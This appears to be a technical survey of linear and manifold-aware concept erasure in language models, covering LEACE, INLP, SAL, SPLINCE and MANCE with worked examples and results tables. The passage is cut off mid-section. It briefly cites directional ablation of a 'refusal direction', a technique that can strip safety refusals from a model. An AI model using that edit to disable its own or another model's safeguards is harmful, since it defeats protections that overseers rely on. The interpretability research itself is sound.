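# Off-manifold side effects of linear concept erasure in language models

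## What concept erasure does to a model's activations

Concept erasure techniques edit a neural network to remove a chosen concept, such as the gender of the person a text describes, from its internal computations. *LEACE* (2023) gives fairness and interpretability as reasons to do this. Erasure is meant to stop a classifier from relying on gender or race, and it lets researchers see how the network's behaviour changes when a concept is removed. Work on language models has added a third reason, which is to remove hazardous knowledge, for instance about biological weapons.

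Linear concept erasure applies simple vector arithmetic to a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. This can produce a combination of activations that no ordinary text would produce, and a model in this state sometimes writes broken or odd text. Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is, whether the unnatural activations cause it, and what to do about it.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

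A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector, that is, a list of numbers of fixed length. The list has 768 entries in the small model GPT-2 and 8,192 in Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model from Meta. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A typical layer, in the description of the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), has two blocks: an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token's vector separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it:

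x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the blocks have added so far, ignoring some rescaling steps (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

An activation is the vector a model computes for one token at one layer. A 100-token prompt in an 80-layer model therefore produces 8,000 activations, each a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

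Each block adds its output to the residual stream without overwriting what is there, so an edit at one layer carries forward into all the later ones. But a later block can add the erased component back, so a single edit in the middle of the stack may not last.

### Probes and concept directions

Researchers test whether activations contain a concept by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from them. They collect activations from labelled texts, fit the probe on some of them and measure its accuracy on the rest. A linear probe only takes a weighted sum of an activation vector's entries and compares it with a threshold.

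A concept direction is a direction in activation space along which a concept varies. The usual method for finding one is to subtract the average activation for one class of text from the average for the other. Dividing the difference by its length gives a unit vector u, and the dot product u·x measures how far an activation x extends along that direction. This method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that abstract concepts correspond approximately to lines or flat subspaces of activation space.

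In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B 100 requests that were in mild tension with common values, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. The model answered 58 and asked a clarifying question in response to the other 42. Jalal-Kamali recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained linear probes to predict which kind of response would follow. Balanced accuracy (chance is 0.5) rose from 0.63 at the first layer to 0.87 at the best layer. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on the activations of a much smaller model that had written none of the responses. Some of what the probe detected was therefore the ambiguity of the prompts, which any competent model represents. High probe accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, but testing whether the model acts on it requires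 an intervention.

### Directional ablation

The simplest such intervention is directional ablation, which subtracts from an activation its component along a concept direction:

x′ = x − (u·x)u

For example, if the activation is x = (3, 4) and the concept direction is u = (0.6, 0.8), then u·x = 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. Erasure subtracts 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which leaves (0, 0) because x points entirely along the concept direction. If u = (1, 0) instead, then u·x = 3 and the result is (0, 4), so only the first entry changes.

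The formula sets every activation's coordinate along u, measured from the origin, to exactly zero, but zero may not be a neutral value. If ordinary text always gives coordinates between 4 and 6, ablation gives the later layers a coordinate they have never received. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes this point and reports that one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense after the edit.

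*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) popularized directional ablation that year and showed two equivalent ways to do it. One can apply the formula to activations while the model runs, or build it into the weights by replacing each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − uuᵀW and treating the bias terms the same way, so that no block adds anything along u.

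Jalal-Kamali used the run-time version, taking the direction from the difference of means at layer 40 and ablating it at all 80 layers so that no later layer could restore the component. On 50 requests not used to fit the direction, the model's clarifying questions fell from 21 to 9. With the two halves of the data swapped, they fell from 23 to 5. As a control, ablating a random direction in the same way gave counts of 19 and 23, though it still changed the wording of more than 40 of the 50 answers each time.

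The random-direction control is good evidence that the fitted direction matters to the behaviour, but weaker evidence about side effects. In 8,192 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost any activation, so ablating it typically moves the activation by only about a ninetieth of its length. A larger change could cause harm even if one this small does not.

Steering, the opposite operation, adds a multiple of a direction to the activation, x + αu, where the experimenter chooses α. When Jalal-Kamali steered the same model towards clarifying questions, their rate rose from 40 per cent without steering to 86 per cent with an added vector about as long as a typical activation at that layer, and the text stayed fluent. Steering can move an activation any distance, while ablation moves it exactly the length of its component along u. Much of the evidence about unnatural activations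 comes from steering, and this difference is a reason to be careful about applying it to erasure.

### What "erased" can mean

A paper that calls a concept erased may mean that a probe cannot predict it from the activations. This property is called guardedness, and it holds when no probe from a given family predicts the concept better than a constant guess. If the family is linear probes, it is called linear guardedness. A linearly guarded concept can still be predicted by a nonlinear probe. For example, suppose one class of text has activations at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the other at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes average to (0, 0), and a logistic regression fitted to the four points has zero weights, so it does no better than a coin flip. But checking whether the two entries have the same sign separates the classes perfectly.

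Erasure can also mean that the model does not use the concept, which is a claim about behaviour. *LEACE* connects this with guardedness by arguing that if the concept influences the output, the activations must carry information about it. If no probe can find that information, the model cannot be using the concept. This argument holds only if the probes are expressive enough relative to the model. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so a linear probe's failure does not prove that the model isn't using the concept. *LEACE* responds that networks seem to encode features in linear subspaces, which would make nonlinear methods unnecessary in practice. This is an empirical assumption that is reasonable for some concepts.

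In the most demanding sense, erasing a concept means removing the facts about it from the model. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) test for this in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* with four-option multiple-choice questions, on which a model without those facts should score about 25 per cent. They also train probes on the internal layers to look for traces of the facts.

These senses tend to go with different kinds of concept. Gender and part of speech, the two examples in *LEACE*, are attributes of a text. Someone can label each word as a noun or a verb, average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. Gandikota and colleagues instead erase knowledge of the Harry Potter novels, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Each of these bodies of knowledge consists of many separate facts, and no obvious pair of classes differs by all of them. One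 can compute a direction that separates passages about Harry Potter from other passages, but this direction marks a topic. Removing it may not remove the facts, and reports of "erasing a concept" often fail to distinguish the two.

### The activation manifold

An activation with 8,192 entries is a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions. Natural activations, which an unedited model produces on ordinary text, seem to occupy only a small part of that space. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) assumes that they lie in a structured region of lower dimension and models this region as a manifold, a surface that may curve through the larger space but has far fewer dimensions. A crumpled sheet of paper, for example, is a two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space. An edited activation outside the region is off-manifold.

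The usual evidence is intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of coordinates that describes a set of points without much loss. Common estimators calculate it from distances between neighbouring points. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) applied one of them to six models whose activations have between 768 and 2,048 dimensions. The estimate peaked at about 19 to 22 in all six, which is 1 to 3 per cent of the available dimensions. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, studied 28 open models and found a common pattern in which the estimate is low in early layers, rises in the middle and falls again towards the output.

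These estimates of intrinsic dimension are less reliable than their consistency suggests. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) point out in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that network layers can stretch distances only up to a fixed factor, so they cannot raise the true intrinsic dimension. Yet the estimates rise in early layers, so they must be measuring something else, probably how evenly the activations spread over different directions. Strictly, a language model's activations do not form a smooth surface. Its inputs are sequences of discrete tokens, so they yield only a countable set of points, which has dimension zero.

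The choice of text also matters. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) found that nouns appear to occupy a higher-dimensional region than prepositions, but that the order reverses when both samples contain 25 distinct words with equal frequency. They also found that in early and middle layers, nearly all of an activation's close neighbours come from the same word in other contexts, so the activations look more like separate word clusters than one continuous surface. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) reports statistical tests that reject the smooth-surface assumption for many tokens in several models, though these tests concern the starting vectors, not the activations of later layers.

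The worry about erasure still applies, because it depends only on the weaker claim that natural activations cluster somewhere. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states this claim as follows. Each layer has a low-dimensional set M such that, for inputs the model handles well, the activation lies within a small distance ε of M with probability at least 1 − δ. The paper leaves the shape of M open. On this definition, being off-manifold is a matter of degree, measured by distance from M. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, under mild assumptions, a steered activation almost surely differs from the activation of every prompt, so a yes-or-no definition would be uninformative.

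Distance could matter because training reduces errors only on the activations that training text produces. It never corrects what the later layers do with activations elsewhere in the space. Xu and colleagues assume that the later layers decode an activation less reliably the further it lies from M. They illustrate this with a restaurant review that reads "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##". In their steering experiments, the model's text was most coherent and relevant with almost no push and became less so as the push grew. This fits the assumption but does not prove that distance is the cause.

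Unpredictable effects can still be harmless, however. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) observes that steered models often still write coherent text, and hypothesizes that the later layers move disturbed activations back towards regions that produce coherent output. If so, a model's activations can be displaced considerably before its text gets worse.

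### Four views and three disputed questions

*LEACE* holds that an eraser should defeat every linear probe while changing the activations as little as possible. Avitan and colleagues argue that the edited activation should also stay on the manifold, a claim they call the Manifold Constraint Hypothesis. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) find that interventions often produce unnatural activations. They argue that many of these are harmless but that some switch on hidden pathways in the network. Gandikota and colleagues prefer to retrain part of the weights, and they make coherent text about the erased subject an explicit goal.

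These views differ on three questions. The first is whether linear erasure removes knowledge or only the form of it that a linear probe can read. The second is whether an erased model writes broken text because its activations are far from natural ones or because the edit destroyed information the model needed. The third is what a test of an erased model should measure besides the absence of the concept.

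## The case for the smallest linear edit

Researchers often judge whether a model needs a concept by erasing it and checking whether the model predicts text worse. This inference is sound only if the edit leaves other information intact, and nobody can list in advance everything else that an activation holds. Belrose and colleagues, in *LEACE*, therefore set two requirements for an eraser. It should hide the concept from every possible linear probe, which requires a proof because a test covers only the probes that someone has trained. It should also change the activations less than any other affine edit that hides the concept this way, to give the rest of their content the best chance of surviving. (An affine edit multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector.) Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), meets both requirements with a formula that needs only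 averages and covariances.

### Earlier erasers

Some linear erasers before LEACE removed far more than they needed to. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear probe to predict the concept and then subtracts from every activation its component along the probe's weight vector. That probe stops working, but a new one can often still predict the concept using another direction. INLP therefore repeats the process on the edited activations until no new probe beats guessing the most common class. The paper tested INLP on GloVe, which assigns one fixed vector to each word. At first, a linear probe separated male-biased from female-biased words perfectly. After 35 rounds, linear probe accuracy was 49.3 per cent, although a small neural network still reached 85 per cent.

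Every round of INLP deletes at least one dimension, along with whatever else the model stored there. Belrose and colleagues showed how this can mislead by repeating an earlier experiment on BERT, an older language model that predicts missing words. The experiment erases part of speech at one layer at a time to find where BERT relies on it. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 of the 768 dimensions, and a probe could still predict part of speech better than chance. LEACE deleted 17, and a linear probe could then find no trace of part of speech. BERT's predictions suffered most when INLP edited layer 6, whereas LEACE edits barely changed them until layer 8 and caused the largest drop at layer 11. When an edit removes almost half the dimensions, the damage to predictions is little evidence of where the model relies on part of speech.

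Another drawback of INLP is that each projection shortens the vector, so the vector shrinks towards zero over many rounds (*Shielded Representations*, 2023). *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) replaced the rounds with a single projection along the difference between the two class averages, which is directional ablation applied to word vectors. The single projection hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and randomly chosen words kept more of their nearest neighbours than they did under INLP. INLP still did better on WEAT, a test of biased word associations.

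*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) treats erasure as a game between a linear probe with weights θ and a matrix P that projects out k dimensions. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) writes the game as

min over θ, max over P: Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, θᵀPxₙ)

where yₙ is the label of activation xₙ and ℓ measures the probe's error. The algorithm, RLACE, takes some steps of gradient descent to improve the probe, then some steps of gradient ascent that change P to make the probe fail, and repeats. Averaging two projection matrices does not generally give another projection matrix, which makes a direct search awkward. RLACE therefore searches over such averages as well and converts the result into a true projection at the end.

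Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) avoided the search in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*. Their method, spectral attribute removal (SAL), computes the covariance between each entry of the activations and the concept's labels. It then uses a matrix decomposition to find the directions in which this covariance is largest, and projects them out.

Belrose and colleagues used short biographies to compare how well LEACE, INLP and RLACE hide a person's gender in BERT's last layer. Only LEACE brought a gender probe down to chance with a small edit. RLACE came close but took about a hundred times as long. After the LEACE edit, the accuracy of a classifier that predicts the person's profession fell from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent.

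### Equal class averages

INLP and RLACE edit the activations and then check whether a probe still works. LEACE can establish this before any probe is trained, using the theorem that a concept is linearly guarded exactly when every class has the same average activation. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) had already defined guardedness formally, and *LEACE* extends the definition to every convex loss, a family of error measures that includes the usual ones for training probes.

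One direction of the proof follows from Jensen's inequality. A linear probe only takes weighted sums, so its output for a class's average activation equals its average output over that class. For a convex loss, replacing the outputs within a class with their average never increases the expected loss. The probe would therefore do at least as well if we replaced every activation with its class average. If all the class averages are equal, the probe then receives the same vector every time and can do no better than a constant guess.

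Conversely, suppose the class averages differ. If a probe starts at the best constant guess, adding a small weight along the difference lowers its cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. The constant guess is therefore not optimal.

The same condition has a form that is easier to compute with. Let zⱼ be 1 for texts in class j and 0 for all others. For each entry xᵢ of the activation,

Cov(xᵢ, zⱼ) = P(class j) × (average of xᵢ in class j − overall average of xᵢ)

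The covariance is therefore zero for every entry and class exactly when the class averages are equal. If C is the matrix of these covariances, an affine edit r(x) = Px + b changes it to PC, so the edit guards the concept exactly when PC = 0. With two classes, this means P must send the difference between the class averages to zero. The projection along that difference meets the condition, and so does SAL if it removes every direction with non-zero covariance. Both methods already achieved linear guardedness, but this had not been proved.

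### The formula

Many matrices satisfy PC = 0, including the zero matrix, which erases everything. LEACE picks the one that moves the activations least. Write μ for the mean activation and Σ for the covariance matrix of the activations. The edit is

r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) Π Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

where Π is the orthogonal projection onto the directions spanned by Σ^(−1/2)C. (If Σ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.)

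For example, suppose activations have two uncorrelated entries, with means 10 and 0 and variances 25 and 4. Two equally common classes have means (11, 1) and (9, −1), so the concept direction is (1, 1). LEACE edits the activation x = (15, 0) as follows.

1. Centre: subtract the mean, which gives (5, 0).
2. Whiten: rescale so that the data vary equally in all directions. Here this means dividing the entries by their standard deviations, 5 and 2, which gives (1, 0). The concept direction becomes (0.2, 0.5).
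3. Project: take the component of (1, 0) along (0.2, 0.5), which is about (0.14, 0.34).
4. Unwhiten: multiply by 5 and 2 again, which gives (0.69, 0.69).
5. Subtract this from x. The result is (14.31, −0.69).

With two classes whose averages differ by a vector d, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − [dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d] d

LEACE thus moves every activation along d, as directional ablation does, but uses a different rule for how far. In the example, an activation that deviates from the mean by (a, b) moves back by (4a + 25b)/29 in each entry. The second entry counts for more because it varies less. A deviation of 2 there is unusual and gives more information about the class than the same deviation in the first entry, which is mostly ordinary variation.

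*LEACE* proves that no other affine edit that guards the concept has a smaller mean squared displacement than its own. This holds for both ordinary distance and Mahalanobis distance, which measures a displacement relative to how much natural activations vary in that direction. The Mahalanobis result is relevant to avoiding unnatural activations, because a short move along a direction in which activations hardly vary can be more disruptive than a long move along one in which they vary widely.

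### Why the best projection is oblique

An oblique projection, which moves points to a subspace at a slant, can guard a concept while moving activations less than an orthogonal projection does. Ravfogel and colleagues had argued that an orthogonal projection does the least harm because it sends each activation to the nearest point of the subspace it projects onto. That is correct for a given subspace, but guardedness only determines which differences the edit must collapse to zero, not where the edited activations should lie.

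*LEACE* gives an example with four activations. One class has (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and the other has (1, 0) and (−1, −2). The first entry carries no information about the class. The second equals the first plus 1 in one class and the first minus 1 in the other. The best orthogonal projection sets the second entry to zero, for a mean squared displacement of 2. The oblique projection replaces the second entry with a copy of the first, which hides the class equally well but reduces the displacement to 1 because the first entry predicts the second fairly well. LEACE in effect replaces what it erases with the best linear prediction from the rest of the activation.

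In the earlier two-entry example, LEACE moves every activation parallel to (1, 1) onto a line through the mean along (25, −4). INLP instead starts from the best linear probe, whose weights are proportional to (4, 25), and its first round moves activations perpendicularly onto a line with the same slope. The class averages, which differed by (2, 2), still differ by about (1.6, −0.3), so INLP needs a second round, which deletes the only remaining dimension.

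### Measuring from the origin

Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved in *MidSteer* that directional ablation is the LEACE edit if the activations have zero mean and identity covariance, meaning that every entry has variance 1 and no two entries correlate. Under these conditions, the mean drops out of the LEACE formula and the whitening steps change nothing, which leaves x − (u·x)u, the formula for directional ablation.

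Their condition is slightly stronger than necessary. The two-class formula also reduces to ablation when the mean has no component along d and d is a principal axis of the activations' spread (an eigenvector of Σ). But researchers choose d because two classes of text differ along it, which gives no reason to expect either property.

When the conditions fail, ablation moves activations further than necessary. The table compares three edits on the two-entry example. Ablation from the mean subtracts the mean μ from x, applies ordinary ablation, and then adds μ back.

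| Edit | Both class averages move to | (15, 0) moves to | Mean squared displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation from the origin | (5, −5) | (7.5, −7.5) | 64.5 |
| Ablation from the mean | (10, 0) | (12.5, −2.5) | 14.5 |
| LEACE | (10, 0) | (14.3, −0.7) | 6.9 |

All three make the class averages equal, so a linear probe fails equally after each. The first figure is the sum of 50 from the mean's component along the concept direction and 14.5 from the spread around the mean. The 50 contributes nothing to erasure, and adding back one constant vector removes it.

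Ablation from the origin moves even the average activation, from (10, 0) to (5, −5). The second entry has a standard deviation of 2, so the edit shifts its mean by 2.5 standard deviations. This avoidable shift may cause some of the odd text that researchers have seen after directional ablation, and that text would then be weak evidence about linear erasure in general.

The drop from 14.5 to 6.9 comes from accounting for the covariance, but it is an average, and some activations move farther under LEACE than under ablation from the mean. For example, an activation at (10, 2) moves by about (1.7, 1.7) instead of (1, 1).

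An even smaller edit is possible if the class label of each activation is available. Oracle LEACE, a variant in the same paper, uses these labels to shift all activations in a class by the same amount, so that the class averages coincide. In the example, this moves every activation by (1, 1) or (−1, −1), a mean squared displacement of 2. Such labels aren't available when a model generates new text, so the variant suits analysis of existing datasets better than deployment.

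Gaintseva and colleagues also offer some evidence that correcting for the mean and covariance matters in practice, but they tested concept switching, which is closer to steering than to erasure. Switching subtracts β times the component that erasure would subtract, so β = 1 is erasure, β = 2 reverses the concept, and larger values go further. They tried to turn toxic answers into helpful ones in Llama-2-7B-chat, and had another language model rate from 0 to 10 how well the answers still expressed four unrelated concepts, such as politeness and mathematics. The unedited model scored 8.46. At β = 3, the version based on plain ablation scored 8.45 and the one based on LEACE scored 8.47. At β = 5, the plain version fell to 3.11 while the LEACE version stayed at 8.47. The correction seems to protect unrelated abilities when β is large, but the benefit could well be smaller at β = 1.

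### Concept scrubbing

Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE at every layer so that later blocks cannot restore the concept. They call this procedure concept scrubbing, and they report that INLP cannot be used for it because its damage accumulates across layers until the model outputs gibberish.

Each edit changes the input to later layers, so an eraser fitted to those layers in the unedited model may miss part of the concept. Concept scrubbing therefore fits LEACE at the first layer, applies it, passes the edited activations to the next layer, and repeats this through the last layer.

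They used it to remove part of speech from seven models in the LLaMA and Pythia families. They labelled the text with an automatic tagger, fitted the erasers on about four million tokens, and evaluated on another four million. They edited the input to each transformer block just after its normalization step, which rescales the activation. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with SAL and with a random-direction control, which projected out a random subspace of the same dimension at every layer. The table gives the number of bits each model needs to encode one byte of text, where lower is better. The last column is a baseline that predicts each token from its overall frequency and ignores the context.

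| Model | No edit | Random subspace | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
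| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

SAL did more damage than LEACE in every model. Both methods aim to remove the same linear information, so Belrose and colleagues attribute the difference to collateral damage, the loss of information that the edit should have left alone. They point out that if they had used only SAL, they would have overestimated how much the models depend on part of speech. This comparison is the best evidence for their view in large language models, but it does not show which feature of LEACE reduces the damage. SAL measures from the origin and ignores correlations between entries, so it differs from LEACE in both of the ways that the two-entry example separates.

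Belrose and colleagues also conclude that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information, because the random control did almost nothing. But that control erased a random subspace of fewer than 20 dimensions, which in LLaMA 7B holds on average less than half a per cent of an activation's squared length. It therefore doesn't test the effect of moving an activation as far as LEACE does, but in an unrelated direction.

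Three of the four Pythia models did worse after LEACE than the baseline that ignores context. Missing information cannot fully explain this, since a model that had lost all knowledge of the context could still score 2.66 by predicting from token frequencies. These models must often have given low probabilities to the actual next token. A network might do that when its layers receive inputs unlike any in training, but the experiment does not test this explanation.

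In the early runs, LEACE also failed more obviously. At certain layers of some models, it made the activations grow until the output was no longer a number. Unlike an orthogonal projection, an oblique projection such as LEACE can lengthen a vector. In the two-entry example, LEACE turns a deviation of (1, −1) from the mean into about (1.7, −0.3), which is almost a quarter longer. The exact formula cannot increase the total variance of the data used to compute its means and covariances, so the growth probably came from numerical error or from activations unlike that data. Belrose and colleagues fixed the problem by blending the LEACE matrix with the orthogonal projection matrix wherever the variance grew. The blend still guards the concept because any weighted average of two matrices that satisfy PC = 0 also satisfies it.

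Part of speech is an extremely broad concept, since nearly every token has one. Belrose and colleagues themselves ask for tests that use much narrower concepts and measure behaviour as well as prediction error.

### Limits of the guarantee

LEACE equalizes the class averages on the data used to fit it. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this equality does not automatically carry over to new data. A linear probe's failure on the fitting data is therefore not evidence that the erasure works on new data, because LEACE guarantees that failure. The guarantee does not cover nonlinear probes.

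Guarding a concept across a whole dataset does not necessarily guard it within subgroups. Ravfogel and colleagues had already warned that a probe may still detect gender among nurses after gender has been guarded across a full set of biographies. A proof by He and colleagues shows that, when a two-valued task and a two-valued concept are statistically associated, no eraser can guard the concept both overall and within each task group without destroying the linear signal for the task. Suppose that 30 per cent of the women in a dataset and 10 per cent of the men are nurses. If an eraser makes the male and female averages equal among nurses and also among everyone else, the overall averages for women and men still differ by 0.2 times the difference between the average nurse and the average non-nurse. Making the overall averages equal too would require erasing the linear difference between nurses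 and other people. He and colleagues tested image models, not language models, and found that the concept remained detectable within groups after LEACE in all four models they tried on photographs of faces.

The biographies show a similar effect in BERT. After LEACE, the gap between the profession classifier's true positive rates for men and women in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158, though gender remained linearly guarded overall.

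A small edit can also remove something useful if the concept and the task lie along similar directions. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) therefore adds a second condition, that the edit must leave the covariance between the activations and a chosen task label unchanged. Its method, which later papers call SPLINCE, uses the edit with the smallest displacement among those that meet both conditions. SPLINCE collapses the same directions as LEACE but places the edited activations in a different subspace.

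Holstege and colleagues show that the choice of subspace matters only in some settings. Training a new linear classifier on the edited activations without regularization (a penalty on large weights) gives identical predictions for LEACE, SAL and SPLINCE, because all three collapse the same directions and the classifier can adapt to the rest. The later layers of a language model usually stay frozen and cannot adapt, so two edits that remove the same linear information can affect them quite differently.

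Holstege and colleagues showed this on the last layer of three Llama models, using sentences about professions that the model continues with "he" or "she". They wanted to remove stereotypes (plumbers are men) and keep facts (a waitress is a woman). They estimated how much the odds of "he" over "she" multiply for each unit of a stereotype score and of a factual score. A multiplier of 1 means no influence. In Llama 2 7B, the stereotype multiplier was 3.59 before editing and between 0.79 and 0.85 after each of the three edits, SAL, LEACE and SPLINCE. The factual multiplier fell from 15.71 to 5.90 with SAL and 12.14 with LEACE. SPLINCE raised it to 24.27, which is also a side effect, though a preferable one. In Llama 3 8B, the factual multiplier fell even with SPLINCE, from 19.02 to 13.43, and fell further with LEACE, to 7.68.

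SPLINCE moves activations farther to achieve this. Holstege and colleagues warn that it can distort the activations and sometimes fails in a model's middle layers. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) instead separate the concept from the task before applying an existing eraser. This raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy by about 22 points on average, with similar leakage. Both results suggest that distance alone is an imperfect measure of an edit's side effects.

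The distance an edit moves activations also doesn't measure how close they land to natural ones. Suppose that natural activations lie evenly around a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, with one class on the right half and the other on the left. The mean is zero and the spread is equal in all directions, so LEACE and ablation are the same edit, which sets the first entry to zero. This moves the activation at (1, 0) to the centre of the circle, the point inside it farthest from the natural activations. Only the activations at the top and bottom stay on the circle. No affine edit that guards the concept moves the activations less on average, but a requirement that they stay near the natural ones, such as Avitan and colleagues propose in *MANCE*, would rule this edit out.

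## The case for keeping edited activations close to natural ones

A different edit would hide the concept while keeping activations on that circle. It would slide each activation along the circle to (0, 1) or (0, −1), whichever is nearer. The first entry would again be zero everywhere, but every edited activation would be one that natural text produces. This edit moves activations farther than LEACE does, with a mean squared displacement of about 0.73 instead of 0.5. It also loses more information, because it keeps only the sign of the second entry, which LEACE leaves unchanged. An edited activation can therefore be natural and still hold very little information, so only experiments can show whether staying on the manifold protects information other than the erased concept.

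In July 2026, Avitan and colleagues argued that edits constrained to the manifold of natural activations preserve the other concepts in an activation better than unconstrained edits with the same effect on the target concept. They call this the Manifold Constraint Hypothesis.

### How MANCE edits an activation

Manifold-aware concept erasure (MANCE) is based on this hypothesis. It needs a stored set of natural activations and a nonlinear probe for the concept, here a small neural network. It edits each activation x over 60 rounds of five steps each.

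1. Find the k stored natural activations nearest to x.
2. Subtract the neighbours' mean from each of them and apply singular value decomposition. This gives a set of perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … and a singular value σ for each, which measures how much the neighbours vary along it. The first r directions span an estimate of the tangent space, the flat surface that best fits the manifold near x.
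3. Compute the probe's gradient at x, the direction in which a small move changes the probe's output fastest, and scale it to a unit vector u.
4. Project u onto the tangent space and multiply its component along each vⱼ by σⱼ. Scale the result to a unit vector û.
5. Move x along û by a tenth of R, the mean distance from x to its k neighbours.

Every eight rounds, MANCE retrains the probe on the edited activations to find whatever the previous probe missed. It sets the number of directions, r, from an estimate of the natural activations' intrinsic dimension, with a minimum of 8.

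For example, suppose x = (2, −5, 7) and its neighbours vary along the first two entries, with singular values 4 and 1, but barely along the third. With r = 2, the tangent space covers only the first two entries. If the probe's gradient is u = (0.48, 0.64, 0.6), projection leaves (0.48, 0.64, 0) and weighting by the singular values gives (1.92, 0.64, 0), so û is about (0.95, 0.32, 0). If R = 5, the activation moves by 0.5, to about (1.53, −5.16, 7). The third entry stays at 7, although the probe uses it, because natural activations near x barely vary there.

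LEACE uses a closely similar weighting. In the earlier two-entry example, the best linear probe had weights proportional to (4, 25). Multiplying them by the variances, 25 and 4, gives (100, 100), which is the direction (1, 1) that LEACE moves along. Weighting by the squares of the singular values would do the same, but using the spread of the neighbours instead of the whole dataset. Avitan and colleagues use the singular values themselves, a milder weighting, because squaring them might also suppress what remains of the concept in low-variance directions.

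In symbols, the last step is

x′ = x − λ(û·x)û, with λ = 0.1R / |û·x|, up to a maximum of 64

With λ = 1, this would be directional ablation along û. In the text experiments λ averaged about 29, so a typical step moves the activation well past zero along û. Replacing û with −û leaves the formula unchanged, so the direction of the step depends on the sign of the activation's coordinate along û, not on the class the probe predicts. The two agree only if the probe's boundary passes close to the origin, so MANCE partly shares directional ablation's dependence on where the origin is.

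The constraint also limits each step but not where the activation ends up. MANCE measures R from the activation's current position to its natural neighbours. If an activation drifts away from them, R grows, the next step can be longer, and nothing pulls the activation back. R can grow by at most 10 per cent a round, which allows roughly a 300-fold increase over 60 rounds. Real activations probably drift much less, but the procedure does not guarantee this.

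### Preparing the activations with LEACE

MANCE++, the version with the best results, makes two linear edits before the first round. The first, LEACE, equalizes the class averages. The classes may still differ in how they spread around that average, and a nonlinear probe can detect the difference. For instance, if one class has coordinates of −1 and 1 along some direction and the other has −3 and 3, squaring the coordinate separates them.

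The second edit, covariance matching, subtracts one class's covariance matrix from the other's and finds the two directions in which the difference is largest. It then removes those directions from every activation. In the four-point example from the first section, one class lay at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the other at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so their spreads differ most along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Removing both directions hides the concept completely, but it also removes everything else, because the space has only two dimensions. In a real model, the edit removes two of at least 896 dimensions.

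MANCE++ applies two edits before its constrained search, and neither is constrained to keep activations near the manifold. The second edit also subtracts components measured from the origin, which can shift the average activation, as directional ablation does. MANCE+ applies only LEACE before the search.

### Two nonlinear rivals

Avitan and colleagues compared these methods with LEACE, INLP and two nonlinear erasers. *Shielded Representations* introduced the simpler of the two, iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP). It trains a small neural network f to predict the concept and moves each activation towards the network's decision boundary, where the network can't tell the classes apart:

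x′ = x − f(x)∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

Iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP) trains a neural network to predict a concept, moves each activation to the network's decision boundary, then trains a new network on the result and repeats. With a linear probe, this procedure is the same as iterative nullspace projection (INLP). On GloVe word vectors, a nonlinear classifier still predicted gender with 94.4 per cent accuracy after INLP and 69.9 per cent after IGBP. How far IGBP moves an activation depends on its distance from the boundary, and the method does not check whether natural activations exist where it puts the edited ones.

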